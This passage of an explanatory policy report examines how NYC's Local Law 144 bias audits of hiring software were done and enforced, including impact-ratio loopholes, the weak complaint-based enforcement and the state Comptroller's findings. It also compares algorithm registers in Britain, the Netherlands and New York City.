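The 53% in the last row is the share of audits with at least one low ratio, whereas the earlier study counted individual ratios and found nine low ones in 386. An audit can contain 23 ratios (two for sex, seven for ethnicity and 14 for combinations of the two), so the share of audits with a low ratio can be much higher than the share of ratios that are low. All the low ratios involved ethnicity, alone or combined with sex.

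Three-quarters of the reports used records of real applicants, and 16% used test data, which the rule permits when an employer has too few records. The source was unclear in the rest. In one report, the auditor generated the scores with a random number function. Random numbers favour no group on average, so such an audit tends to give ratios near 1 however the software treats people. In another, the test data produced exactly the same selection rate for every group.

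Real records can mislead too, because employers may rely on an audit that pools data from several companies. A reader usually can't tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted reports on HireVue's software that appeared to contain results from the same calculations. Yet these companies may use the software differently, for example by setting different cut-offs.

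The cut-off matters because the rule for scoring software is based only on how many applicants score above the median. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply to the lender's New York branch, and 520 of the men and 480 of the women score above the median. The impact ratio is 0.48/0.52 = 0.92. But if the lender interviews only the top 200, and these are 130 men and 70 women, the ratio for interviews is 0.07/0.13 = 0.54. The lender could publish the 0.92 and comply with the law.

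Missing personal details create a further problem. Many applicants don't state their sex or ethnicity, and auditors leave them out of the calculation. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much difference these people could make. If x applicants have no recorded group, the selection rate of any one group must lie between

selected / (applicants + x) and (selected + x) / (applicants + x)

where "selected" and "applicants" count the group's known members. Suppose 200 of 400 men and 135 of 300 women advance, and 100 people gave no sex. The published ratio is 0.45/0.50 = 0.90. If all 100 were women and none advanced, the women's rate would be 135/400 and the ratio 0.68. If all 100 were women and all advanced, it would be 1.18.

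Among the audits that reported how many people were missing, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 on this calculation. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that this is a worst case, since the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that the missing people were distributed among the groups like everyone else, the figure fell to 28%, which still makes many of the reassuring ratios unreliable. Auditors are also allowed to leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, an exemption that mostly affected Native American and Pacific Islander applicants.

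Employers and vendors nevertheless presented the results confidently. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version of the audit didn't give the number of applicants in each group.

Tools are also hard to follow over time, because employers often replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address. Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. The 12 missing successors are another case of null compliance, because an employer that has stopped using the software needs no new audit. They recommend that the enforcing agency collect all audits in one place, keep the old versions and prescribe a machine-readable format. This would spare researchers months of searching, but it wouldn't affect employers that have decided they are not covered.

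### How the city enforced the law

The department relied on complaints. In June 2025 its commissioner at the time told the City Council that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to make up for this when the law passed (Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). She said that few people had complained and that the department would continue its "education-first approach".

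The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined this system for the two years from July 2023 and called it ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the department found one problem when it reviewed the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies. The department had not used its own workbook for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office.

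The Comptroller's staff also made test complaints to the city's 311 information line, and 75% of these calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was advised to complain to the employer. They write for DCI Consulting Group, which conducts these bias audits and produced all the reports in which Gerchick and colleagues suspected duplicated results.

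The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations, but it had hardly looked for any, and complaints are a poor substitute for investigating. To complain, a candidate has to know that the employer used software, guess how much weight it carried, search for an audit and then get through to the right office. Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026) reports that only two complaints arrived in the period the Comptroller examined. The number may be low because employers complied, but given the test calls, the complaints procedure is probably part of the reason.

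The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, training for its staff and closer reviews of published audits, including demonstrations of the software. It declined to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found, though it may look into some of them. Wright and colleagues had thought the department lacked the power to investigate on its own initiative. The Comptroller concluded that the law allows such investigations, so the department's inaction was at least partly a choice.

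### What changed in 2026

The leadership has changed more than the rules. Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission, became commissioner early in the year. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget, more staff, a new division for research and data analysis, and a focus that includes algorithmic decisions. The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. In the autumn, Levine presented an AI strategy that stresses enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*.

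In May a council member proposed an office within the department to handle complaints about AI and recommend enforcement. The summary in the New York City Council's *NYC Council Introduction 919* (2026) refers to consumer protection laws and doesn't mention hiring, so the office might not help job candidates much. A separate law, the New York City Council's *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026), requires a study of how algorithmic tools affect city workers, but it doesn't cover private employers.

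The duties look the same as in 2023. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page still invites complaints about missing audits, summaries and notices. A more active department could check the audits employers have published, but to find employers that wrongly consider themselves exempt, it would have to ask how much weight recruiters give to the tools' output.

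### Registers of government algorithms

A register of algorithms is meant to show the public which systems a government uses and who is responsible for them. It needn't contain test results.

Britain's version is the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a form that the government introduced in 2021 and made compulsory for central departments in February 2024. It covers tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that deal with the public directly. The first part of each record gives a short plain-language description and a contact address. In the second part, the department names the tool's owner and any supplier, and explains why it uses the tool, how staff use the output, what data and model the tool contains, and which risks the department has assessed. If a British department ran the example lender's formula, it would have to explain what role the score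 of 48 plays in the decision, but it wouldn't have to publish the weights.

Departments were slow to fill in the form. The government had published 33 records by January 2025, and Parliament's Public Accounts Committee complained about the slow progress that March. When the National Audit Office surveyed 87 public bodies in autumn 2023, 32 were already using AI, some for more than one purpose. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the survey included internal tools that need no record, and the standard also covers simple algorithms that aren't usually considered AI. Peter Kyle, then the minister responsible, admitted in late 2024 that the public sector had not taken transparency about algorithms seriously enough. The duty to publish is government policy rather than an act of Parliament, and departments that ignore it face no fine.

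The Dutch Algorithm Register opened in December 2022. An entry typically states the system's purpose, whether it is in use, its legal basis, the data it processes, how humans are involved, and which assessments the organisation has carried out. Here too, publication is a political commitment, and high-risk systems are to be published first. In October 2024 the Netherlands Court of Auditors reported that 70 central government organisations had disclosed 433 AI systems to it, and that only 5% of these were in the register. The count included experiments, many of which the organisations had not yet promised to register. But it also relied on what the organisations reported, so it could have missed systems.

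An entry can also be out of date, like the one for Amsterdam's Smart Check, which left out the disappointing pilot. A register with no editor depends on each organisation to correct its own entries, even when the correction is embarrassing.

New York City publishes a similar list of the algorithmic tools its agencies report each year. According to City & State (2026), the state Comptroller criticised the city for relying on agencies to report their own tools. A city spokesperson replied that the list published in March 2026 contained a record number of tools. That is progress, but the total doesn't show how many tools are missing. The New York City Council (2025) passed a package of bills that would have an independent office audit agencies' tools, investigate complaints and publish a list of the systems it had assessed before agencies began using them. The public would then no longer depend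 only on what agencies choose to report.

Governments could test whether a register is complete without waiting for such an office. An auditor could compare the entries with ministries' software contracts and invoices. This would miss systems that ministries build themselves, but it would give an estimate that doesn't come from the people responsible for registering. The Comptroller's staff tried something similar for hiring software when they searched federal discrimination cases and consumer complaints for companies that the law might cover.

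### Where publication had an effect

Some employers stopped using the software. One company told Wright and colleagues that, to comply with the law, it doesn't use automated hiring tools for jobs in New York City, though it uses them elsewhere. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) also reports that some employers avoided such tools even though nobody was enforcing the law. It is uncertain whether candidates gained from this, because recruiters who read applications without software can also be biased, and no law requires employers to publish impact ratios for them.

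Another employer instead removed its audit from its website before the Cornell search began. The audit had shown ratios below 0.8 in two demographic categories. The employer may have stopped using the software in New York, in which case the removal could be legitimate, but it didn't reply when the researchers asked.

The law's supporters expected job seekers to read the audits and avoid employers with poor results, which would push vendors to improve their software. Few job seekers could have done so, because none of the 18 reports in the Cornell search explained the figures well enough to help someone decide whether to apply. Only three of the notices mentioned what kinds of data the software used. Neither study of the audits identified an employer that had corrected its software because of a published ratio.

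Other people did read the audits. The 32 companies that the department and the Comptroller reviewed came from lists compiled by researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union. Without the published reports, the Comptroller's staff could not have found the 17 potential violations or shown how superficial the department's reviews were.
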